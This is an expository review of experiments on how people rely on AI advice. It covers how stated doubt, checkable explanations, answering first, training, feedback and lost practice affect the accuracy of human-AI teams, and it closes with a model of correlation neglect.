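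Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured how an AI's stated doubt affects people's final decisions. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. In one AI group, half of the answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could search the internet.

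| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt raised accuracy by nine percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People who saw first-person doubt easily beat the AI, which was right on half of the questions, but no group with the AI did better than people working alone. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in human-AI teams.

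The AI did harm partly by replacing a better source, people's own internet searches. People without the AI based 93% of their answers on their own search, compared with 19% for people whose AI expressed no doubt. On questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for those who used it. The AI users also finished sooner, taking 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1.

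The researchers assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so they appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones. They told people nothing about which answers to reject, yet they helped, probably because they prompted people to look for other evidence. In the first-person group, doubt raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If these rates held for an AI that is right in a share q of cases, random doubt would help only when

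8.4 × (1 − q) > 3.0 × q

Stating doubt at random would do more good than harm only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. With a more accurate AI, developers would need to attach doubt mainly to answers that are likely to be wrong. The 74% threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 92 people.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models were often overconfident and that the doubt they expressed was a poor guide to their errors. Showing uncertainty as numbers also has problems. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) asked people about answering medical questions with uncertainty displays. Some said they did not understand how the system had worked out its certainty, and others simply trusted the AI. Many checked its answers, including people who saw no uncertainty information, because they already knew that AI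 makes mistakes.

First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, and their average rating fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of five. As in the experiment with food photographs, people gave higher ratings to the design with which they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

### What companies recommend

Microsoft employees took part in both experiments by Kim and colleagues, and the company has turned such research into advice for people who build AI products. A research synthesis from Microsoft (2024) identifies several measures that reduce over-reliance: first-person expressions of doubt, explanations meant to help people check an answer, and an AI's critiques of its own output.

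The later guidance, a technical report titled *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025), is for product teams. Teams first estimate the risk of overreliance by asking what mistakes the AI makes, how easily users can spot them, what harm the mistakes could do and how much the users know. According to the framework, rare mistakes may be harder to detect, so a more accurate AI does not necessarily remove the risk.

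Teams then work towards three goals. Users should have realistic expectations of the AI, which a team can encourage with introductory screens and disclaimers. They should know when to check an answer, so the design might highlight uncertain words or ask for confirmation before an action. Checking should also be easy, for example because sources are nearby. For the third goal, Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* recommends testing designs with users and measuring their accuracy, time and satisfaction.

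The guidance repeatedly warns that such measures can backfire, because even wrong explanations can increase trust and the mere presence of sources can make people trust an answer more. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that teams must test each measure with users. The warning fits the finding that explanations lowered accuracy on Theta's wrong answers from 21.8% to 17.2%. But the framework does not include comparisons of users with the AI working alone, or with people who have no AI. Without those comparisons, a team could reduce over-reliance, as first-person doubt did on the medical questions, and still not know whether the product improves decisions.

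Microsoft cites a feature of Google's Gemini as an example of good design. When a user clicks "Double-check response", Gemini searches for content similar to each statement in its answer. It then highlights statements in green or orange, or leaves them plain, depending on what it finds, and a pop-up explains the colours. The feature combines sources with a visible sign of doubt, and it saves users from having to search for each statement themselves.

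Microsoft's *Google Gemini* credits these techniques with the "potential to foster appropriate reliance" and adds the usual warning that they can backfire. It cites no experiment on whether people decide better with the feature, and none appears to have been published. More people may act on a colour than on a link, because noticing a colour is easier than opening a link. But the colours show whether similar content exists on the web, and a popular mistake may be repeated widely there. A green highlight on a wrong statement could then make people surer of it, as a fluent explanation does. Users must also click to start the check, and most of Theta's users didn't click on anything.

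## When an explanation makes advice easier to check

Opening sources takes time and effort, which may be why so few of Theta's users did it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. The rival view is that over-reliance is a bias people can hardly avoid, because an explanation anchors them on the AI's answer or makes them trust it more.

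A simple version of this trade-off supposes that the AI is right with probability p and that a person who checks always ends up with the right answer. Checking is then worthwhile if

(1 − p) × value of a right answer > effort of checking

An explanation can encourage people to check an AI's advice by making it easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the explanations in earlier experiments didn't make checking easier. Working through a written rationale for an LSAT answer, for example, takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question, so people may as well accept the advice or ignore it.

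### The maze experiments

Five studies with 731 people tested the account. Participants saw mazes with four possible exits and had to find the one connected to the starting point. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, compared with 83.5% for unaided people in pilot studies. The main explanation was a coloured line tracing a path from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could spot the mistake. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

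The researchers varied the effort in two ways. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side, and the larger ones took much more work to solve. Some participants also got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line, and had to match each word to a step in the maze. Another study varied the benefit by paying participants one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

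The table shows how these changes affected over-reliance. The ratios are converted from the paper's published estimates, which appear to be log-odds. A ratio of 2 means the odds of accepting wrong advice were twice as high in the first condition as in the second.

| Comparison | Maze | Ratio of odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Advice alone against traced path | Small | 1.2 | 0.2–8.8 |
| Advice alone against traced path | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7–8.0 |
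| Advice alone against traced path | Large | 5.7 | 2.4–15.8 |
| Written directions against traced path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7–16.1 |
| Written directions against traced path | Large | 5.1 | 2.0–13.1 |
| One-cent bonus against 50-cent bonus | Large | 2.5 | 1.5–4.3 |

Traced paths clearly reduced over-reliance in the large mazes, and did so again in the study with bonuses. Written directions described the same paths but had no detectable advantage over advice alone in mazes of any size. Since both explanations contained the same information, the difference must have come from how easily people could use it.

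Traced paths had no clear effect on over-reliance in small or medium mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit in medium mazes but none in small ones, where finding the exit is about as easy as following a line. The small-maze result does little to confirm that they were right about small mazes, because the interval runs from a fivefold increase in the odds of over-reliance to a nearly ninefold reduction. The intervals for the three sizes overlap so much that we can't be sure the paths helped more in larger mazes.

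The larger bonus reduced over-reliance, as the account predicts. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, checking a maze is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the participants' base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal about 30 seconds of work and less than one second. Multiplying the reward by 50 cut the odds of over-reliance by a factor of only 2.5, so people probably had other reasons to get the mazes right, and some said they enjoyed them. The same formula implies that people will check a better AI less often. If the AI were right 98% of the time, checking a 50-cent maze would be worth one cent.

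In the last study, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to measure how much pay people would give up for an explanation. People chose between doing a maze with advice alone for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers raised the lower offer when people refused it and cut it when they accepted. People gave up about 17 more credits for a traced path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more (just under two cents) for a traced path than for written directions. People evidently value explanations that save them work, although this doesn't prove that they weigh effort against benefits each time they decide whether to check.

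A smaller study tested how far over-reliance could fall. One version of the explanation turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit. But software that can colour the line this way has already detected the error, so it could reject the answer without involving a person. This kind of explanation is more useful when people can recognise a mistake that software can't.

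These explanations were also unusually good because a wrong answer always came with a visibly impossible path. In the large mazes, people who saw traced paths were more accurate than people who received only advice. But the paper's tests compare groups of assisted people with each other, not with the AI's 80% accuracy, so they do not establish complementary performance.

Before turning to mazes, the team had registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The harder version had five paragraphs instead of one, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The team stopped the studies early because the effects looked small, and concluded that five paragraphs had not been much harder, since many participants said they had skimmed. That may be right, but they judged the difficulty after seeing the results. They explain the 2021 experiment similarly,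 suggesting that its reviews were too easy and its LSAT explanations too complicated. Since a null result can be explained in either way, researchers need to measure effort in advance, for example by timing how long people take to solve a case and how long they take to check an explanation of it.

### Why explanations might need to allow verification

Fok and Weld (2022), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply a similar idea to complementary performance. Both had worked on the 2021 experiment. Their argument has four steps:

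1. Most explanations describe how a model reached its answer.
2. A person deciding a particular case needs to know whether the answer is right.
3. A description of the model's reasoning seldom settles this, because a model can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason and a right answer for a bad one.
4. An explanation can therefore produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

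A path traced through a maze lets people check the AI's answer because the path is the solution. Anyone who follows it to the exit without meeting a wall knows the answer is right, however the AI found it. Highlighted words in a review don't allow this kind of check. Suppose an AI calls a beer review positive and highlights "wonderful aroma". Even if that phrase influenced the answer most, the reviewer may go on to call the beer undrinkable. To find out, the reader has to read the rest of the review, which means doing the whole task themselves.

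Explanations in the same format can differ in how much they help a person check an answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle a factual question, although it looks much like the highlighting in a review. Even a justification that the model made up afterwards, rather than an accurate record of its computation, would work if a person could use it to check the answer.

Fok and Weld give an example that shows how valuable perfect verification would be. An AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. They accept its right answers and do the other cases themselves. If the AI's accuracy is q and the person's is h, the team's expected accuracy is

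q + (1 − q) × h

With an AI that is right 10% of the time, a person who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. With the accuracy figures from the maze studies, 80% for the AI and 83.5% for people, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.835 = 96.7%. It assumes that people do as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others. Even if they do worse, a person advised by a much stronger AI will do better than the AI alone, as long as they can solve some of the cases it gets wrong.

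Research on human groups supports the argument. Psychologists found that a group solving mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, if that member could demonstrate it to the others and they knew enough to recognise a correct solution.

### Forecasts and counterexamples

Nobody can verify a forecast at the time of the decision. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical files, one of whom later defaults while the other repays. No explanation based on the files could show which applicant will default. They conclude that explanations help little when chance plays a large part, and none of the experiments they list on reoffending, lending or stock prices achieved complementary performance. However, in nearly all of those experiments the explanations showed how much each factor had counted in the AI's answer, so the type of explanation may have contributed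 to the poor results as much as the task did.

An explanation can also improve a forecast without verifying it. Suppose an AI predicts that an applicant will repay, mainly because of a steady salary, and the loan officer knows the applicant has just lost that job. The explanation gives the officer a good reason to lower the estimate, although the applicant may still repay. Fok and Weld allow for such cases by treating verification as a matter of degree. They mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, which should make a doctor suspicious. This broader view of verification makes their claim more plausible but also weaker. If anything that helps a person judge the answer counts as verification, the claim amounts to little more than that explanations help when they provide evidence about the answer.

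Even in a maze, a path is better at confirming the AI's answer than at refuting it. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route is impossible, but another route to the same exit may exist, so the person still has to solve the maze. Fok and Weld also consider a maze in which the task is to find the nearest of three exits. They expect that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would produce complementary performance. People could easily compare the three lengths, but they could not fully verify the answer, because they would have to trust that the AI had found the shortest path to each exit.

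Fok and Weld's review of 29 tasks from earlier papers includes three apparent counterexamples. People achieved complementary performance on the reviews and LSAT questions of the 2021 experiment, and in an image classification experiment, even though the explanations did not let them verify the answers. Fok and Weld set these cases aside because people also did so when shown only the AI's advice and confidence. That is reasonable, since we can't credit an explanation with a success that happened without it. But they also cite the image experiment as evidence that explanations can lead to complementary performance by exposing bad errors, which is hard to reconcile with setting it aside.

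Five of the 29 tasks support Fok and Weld's claim more directly: the mazes, trivia questions, factual questions about Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with the AI. But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. Their judgement matters because written rationales appear among both the successes and the failures. A stricter test would have other people rate how checkable each explanation is before anyone measures the team's performance.

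### New tests in 2026

Three papers from 2026 bear on these ideas. They cover four tasks, and the team clearly beat the AI on only one.

| Task | AI alone | People with the AI | People alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Used-car prices | 75% | 61.8–66.9% | not measured |
| Fact-checking | 50% | not measured | not measured |
| Visual puzzles | 60% | 53.5–60.5% | 24.6% |
| LSAT questions | 60% | 47.0–72.5% | not measured |

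An AI that combines several kinds of data could show what it concludes from each, so that people can see when the conclusions conflict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photos, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined advice. Some also saw the two separate assessments, some also saw a written explanation, and some saw all three.

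Accuracy was 61.8% with the combined advice alone, 63.1% with the separate assessments, 63.9% with an explanation and 66.9% with both. Only the gain from explanations was statistically significant, and it was narrowly so. All four groups would have done better to accept every recommendation. When people overruled the AI, it had been right about two thirds of the time.

Neither addition helped people tell right advice from wrong. The separate assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice by a similar amount and did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice. Almost all of the effect of the separate assessments came from cars on which the two agreed, and seeing them disagree changed almost nothing. When the two agreed, people who saw the agreement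 rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who did not see it.

Mishra and colleagues relate this to Fok and Weld's argument, because both additions described how the system had reached its advice without providing new evidence about the car. The result fits that argument. However, the researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Disagreement was therefore no sign of an error, and people lost nothing by ignoring it. The experiment shows that agreement can persuade people even when it is uninformative, but not whether they would use disagreement well if it did signal errors.

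Warren and colleagues gave people something closer to a way to check the AI's verdict. In their fact-checking experiment, two passages of evidence were one click away on the same screen as the verdict. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. According to the evidence, the original quotation said this only about badly placed windmills, so a reader could confirm that the AI was right to call the claim false.

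Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, many more than had opened Theta's links. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so these choices were appropriate about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who accepted everything. But choosing more research doesn't produce an answer, so we can't compare the team's accuracy with the AI's. Everyone also had access to the evidence, so we can't tell how much it helped.

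People who relied more on the explanations tended to trust the AI more (a correlation of 0.26), and people who relied more on the evidence tended to trust it less (−0.29). These correlations are weak, and distrust may have led people to the evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Explanations may also have replaced some of the checking, since 83% of the people without a written explanation opened every passage, compared with 55–57% of those who had one. Checking also depends on the quality of the evidence. The researchers hid the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a passage was reliable.

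In pilot sessions, participants had to say whether each claim was true. They often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to bring attention back to the AI's verdict. If people can settle a claim from the evidence, they may not need a verdict. Google DeepMind has tested an approach based on this idea.

Cohen and colleagues found that the most useful kind of support differed between tasks. In addition to the LSAT experiment described earlier, they gave visual puzzles to 100 people in five groups of 20. People working alone solved 24.6%. The groups that had the AI's advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. The group that saw probabilities scored highest, but only half a percentage point above the AI's own 60%.

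On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5's written explanations helped people use right advice and reject wrong advice, as checkable explanations should. People who saw them accepted 89% of the right recommendations and corrected 48% of the wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% for people who saw only the advice. As a result, the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations reached 72.5% accuracy. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, and accuracy stayed at 47.0% when people saw probabilities.

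Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to use on a verbal question than on a visual pattern, where people have to translate the words back into shapes. This would fit the cost-benefit account, but the comparison can't show that the task caused the difference. The tasks also used different AIs, with the puzzle explanations coming from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and the puzzle groups did not all see the same puzzles.

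It also can't explain why ChatGPT-5's text worked better than the experts' on the same questions. The researchers had asked the model for a sentence or two on each of the four options, so readers could compare its case for the recommended answer with its comments on the alternatives. This resembles Fok and Weld's idea of showing a path to every exit. But explaining the top two answers to LSAT questions had brought no benefit in 2021, so the quality of the newer model's writing may have mattered more. Researchers could test this by showing some people the comments on all four options and others only the comment on the recommended one.

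## Answering first, training and practice

An explanation that is easy to check still helps only the people who check it. *Cognitive forcing* interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think before accepting an answer. Medicine already uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing for AI advice with 199 crowdworkers.

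### Delaying the advice

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and recommended replacing another one, so an attentive person could notice the mistake.

Some people saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. In one version, they also saw a note when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs delayed the advice and explanation. People either answered first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the picture, or clicked a button when they wanted help. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

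| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Delaying the advice cut the share of wrong recommendations that people followed from 64% to 48%, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and every group stayed well below the AI's 75%.

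The middle row suggests why. Forcing gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lost about five when it was right. If those rates held for an AI that is right in a share q of cases, forcing would raise accuracy only when

19 × (1 − q) > 5 × q

or when q is below about 79%. This is a rough figure, because small rounding errors in the published averages change it by several points. It does suggest that forcing suits a mediocre AI better than a very accurate one.

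People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of five). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, although those two differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helps some people more than others. They split participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that those who enjoy it benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers with both the ingredient and its best replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this measure. It rose from 3% to 6% among the others, which could be chance. The evidence for a difference is weak, because they tested each half separately and never compared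 the two gains. For identifying the ingredient, the gains were similar, at 21 and 17 points. The ratings differed more clearly, with forcing lowering trust only among people high in need for cognition.

The type of forcing question may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another worked out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group asked only about assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and the group asked only about changes accepted them most often.

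Only the difference between those two groups was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than none. The paper's follow-up analysis ranks the four groups for accuracy in the opposite order, which looks as if a variable was coded in reverse. Participants found both questions together most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce how many faulty drafts they accepted.

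### When a first answer gets in the way

Asking people to answer first risks making them defend what they have already said, as the clinical data sets described earlier suggest. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

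Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment changed their diagnosis in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. When the AI reported a finding, they reported it too 65% of the time, compared with 71% for radiologists who saw the assessment from the start. Those who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Both groups spent an average of just over three minutes on each image.

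The AI was right on 94% of findings, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw its assessment immediately and 90% for those who answered first. Accuracy is a blunt measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would score 93%. A comparison limited to the findings on which experts usually agree is more informative:

| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist answers first |
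|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy when AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered first scored two points lower when the AI was right and four points higher when it was wrong, so answering first would help overall only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time. With so few radiologists, these differences could be chance, but they match the pattern in the meal experiment: answering first protects people from bad advice but also makes them less open to good advice.

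People hold on to an answer partly because they are confident in it. In 206 cases from Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the effect did not simply reflect confident people giving better answers. The analysis was exploratory and involved only 27 people, but it suggests that answering first does the most harm when people are confident and wrong, and a design that only delays the AI's advice does nothing to correct that confidence.

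### Teaching people where the AI fails

Training could solve this problem if it taught people in advance which advice to doubt. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated such training, known as onboarding, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software searches past decisions for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in a written rule, and people study these rules before they start work.

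The training improved accuracy when people had an AI's help with images, but not when GPT-3.5 helped them answer exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They judged whether a type of question was worth teaching by two quantities:

coverage = the AI's errors on this type ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers on this type ÷ right answers on this type

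They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, five types of problem met this standard for GPT-3.5 and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one type did, with 11.2% of the errors. Both models therefore had error patterns that would be useful to teach. The 2023 software also described known patterns imprecisely. Its descriptions never averaged more than 3.25 out of five for how well they matched the patterns, while descriptions from another language model that was simply shown the errors often scored close to four.

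Stringham and colleagues then repeated the training on exam questions with a different measure. Twenty people said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI, studied the rules, and went through the same questions again. Eighteen got better at judging when the AI would fail. The result is encouraging but weak, because there was no untrained group for comparison and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Some participants also applied the rules to the wrong questions, and correct judgements on moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%.

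Better judgement of the AI's failures need not improve decisions, and the error ratio shows why. An AI with an error ratio e on some type of question is right in a share 1 ÷ (1 + e) of those cases. Someone who follows the rule "don't use the AI for these" and answers alone with accuracy h gains only if

h > 1 ÷ (1 + e)

With an error ratio of 0.5, the person must be right more than 67% of the time. If a question is hard for both the person and the AI, accepting the AI's answer can be the person's best option even when they know the AI is unreliable. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help people who recognise they shouldn't use the AI but can't do the task themselves.

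### What people learn from feedback

Berger and colleagues argue that people can also learn an AI's weaknesses by working with it, provided they find out which answers were right. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced their reanalysis in October 2026 in idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), which presents the argument as a reason to think that earlier research underestimated human–AI teams. Among the 74 papers described earlier, teams with explanations tended to beat their better member only in the few that also gave people feedback. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

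According to the paper, feedback could teach people which features of a case matter, when the AI is reliable, and how good they are themselves. An explanation would give them something to connect with each outcome, such as a type of evidence that often misleads the AI. The reanalysis can't show which of these things people learned, because most of the papers report only an average over the whole session. In the three data sets where Berger and colleagues could follow people case by case, people learned to side with a better AI only when they had informative signals. Siding with a better AI can't by itself make a team more accurate than that AI.

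Jones and colleagues ran a randomised test of feedback. People answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When people received feedback after each conversation, they accepted the chatbot's position 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without feedback, they did not learn to prefer the reliable chatbot. People relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, so most of what they learned was to trust a bad one less.

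Participants mainly learned a general opinion of the assistant. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right in four conversations then argued for a false answer with some participants. It moved their confidence 46 points towards that answer, compared with 45 points for right and wrong answers together. Its good record had made people easier to mislead on the next question. This trust is appropriate when an assistant is usually right, but it does not mean that people can catch the assistant's rare errors.

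Feedback doesn't always change behaviour either. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes cases where feedback leaves people's stated view of the AI unchanged, changes it too little, or changes it without affecting how much they rely on the AI. People also learn from wrong explanations. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study of 160 people, incorrect explanations shown with correct advice led people to reason in flawed ways, and they understood less about how to do the task afterwards. Measuring only whether they took the right advice would miss this harm.

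People can also learn from an AI how sure to be of their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised 100 times with feedback, then practised while seeing the predictions of an AI that was 94% accurate, and then judged 120 images alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers.

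Only the group that saw the cautious display became better calibrated. Its calibration error, on a scale where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to about 0.04, while the other groups' errors stayed about the same. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, with no clear difference between them. The people who saw cautious probabilities probably learned mainly to be less certain in general, rather than to recognize which cells were hard to judge. That could still help someone who would otherwise reject good advice out of overconfidence, but the experiment did not test how people used advice later. Cautious probabilities may also suit training better than working with the AI, because understating its accuracy could lead people to reject its advice.

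### Losing practice

People can also become less capable if they let the AI do the work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had the solutions and would give them on request. The other group worked without it. Each session lasted 10 to 15 minutes, including a final test of three problems without AI. The researchers compared how many problems each group solved and how many it skipped, using skipping to measure persistence.

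| Trial | Solved: after AI help | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI help | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

While the AI was available, people with it solved more fraction problems and skipped fewer. After it was removed, they did worse than people who had never had it. The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second trial, they screened people with a test before anyone had help, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping was no longer significant in that trial, but it was significant in the reading trial.

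How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of participants said they had mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group with no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation may explain part of the result. But the groups had done about equally well on the first test, and the pattern fits an earlier school experiment that Liu and colleagues cite. In that experiment, help from GPT-4 during mathematics practice lowered later unaided performance, and a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

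The trials can't show whether people lost skill or just missed out on practice. People without the AI worked through about a dozen fraction problems, and both groups saw the right solution after a mistake. The final test also came immediately after people lost the AI without warning, and their pay did not depend on right answers. They may have been unwilling to do by hand what had taken one click a minute earlier. Any of these explanations matters for a team whose human member has to take over when the AI fails.

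Such a loss lowers the team's score in the earlier example of 100 questions. If the person on the team that scored 84.7 can no longer answer four of the 13 questions that only the person had right, the score falls by two, because the team had kept half of those answers.

| | Before | After losing skill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 75 | 71 |
| AI alone | 80 | 80 |
| Team | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Gain over the person | 9.7 | 11.7 |
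| Gain over the AI | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The team has become worse, but its augmentation has grown because the person it is compared with has declined further. An organisation that measured only how much the AI helps its staff would see an improvement. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) recommends judging an interaction by its lasting effects as well as its immediate results, and letting each alternative build up its own history of learning. Here, that means including people who have kept practising without the AI. The paper also warns that giving a task back to a person does not immediately restore their skill at it. Practice can also make help less valuable, as when Google DeepMind's assistance stopped helping raters who had become better at the task.

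The trials are a poor basis for predicting effects on professionals, because Liu and colleagues tested members of the public on short exercises and measured nothing an hour or a day later. Daily use might deepen the effect, or people might adjust to it. Liu and colleagues mention an observational study of endoscopists that raised the possibility of lost skill after exposure to AI, but other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. To find out how prolonged use affects experts, researchers would have to follow them for months, have some do regular cases without the AI, and test everyone unaided at intervals.

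## When the AI repeats what the person already knows

People who keep their skills can still misjudge what an AI's agreement is worth. Suppose a doctor thinks a fracture is as likely as not, and an X-ray then makes it 75% likely, or odds of 3 to 1. An AI that has read the same X-ray in the same way also reports 75%. If the doctor treats its report as a second opinion, the odds become

3 × 3 = 9 to 1

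or 90%. But the AI has added no evidence, so the correct figure is still 75%. The mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*.

In this case the doctor is overconfident but still reaches the right diagnosis. Double-counting can change the diagnosis when the doctor also has evidence that the AI lacks. Suppose a physical examination points against a fracture by 5 to 1. Together with the X-ray, this gives odds of 3 to 5 for a fracture, a probability of 38%, so the doctor should conclude that there probably isn't one. If the doctor counts the AI's report as new evidence, the odds become 9 to 5, a probability of 64%, and the doctor concludes that there probably is a fracture.

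### A model of repeated evidence

On 30 November 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a mathematical model of this problem. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, imagine that the person and the AI each hold a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. The more clues either has, the more accurate they are alone. The model measures overlap from the person's side:

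overlap = clues that both have ÷ all the AI's clues

A person who ignores the overlap completely combines the two opinions as follows:

final odds = person's odds × (AI's odds)^w

Here w is the weight the person gives the AI's advice. It is 1 for someone who takes the advice at face value and lower for someone who discounts it. Kong and colleagues call this weight "trust", although it describes what people do with the advice rather than their attitude to the AI.

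In the model, a person who correctly accounted for the overlap and gave the AI its proper weight would always do at least as well as either partner alone. With correlation neglect, the best arrangement depends on the overlap and the AI's accuracy. The table applies the paper's formulas to a person who is right 76% of the time when working alone and takes advice at face value.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
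|---:|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | AI up to 86% accurate | AI above 86% |
| 50% | Never | AI up to 82% accurate | AI above 82% |
| 70% | AI below 67% | AI 67–79% accurate | AI above 79% |
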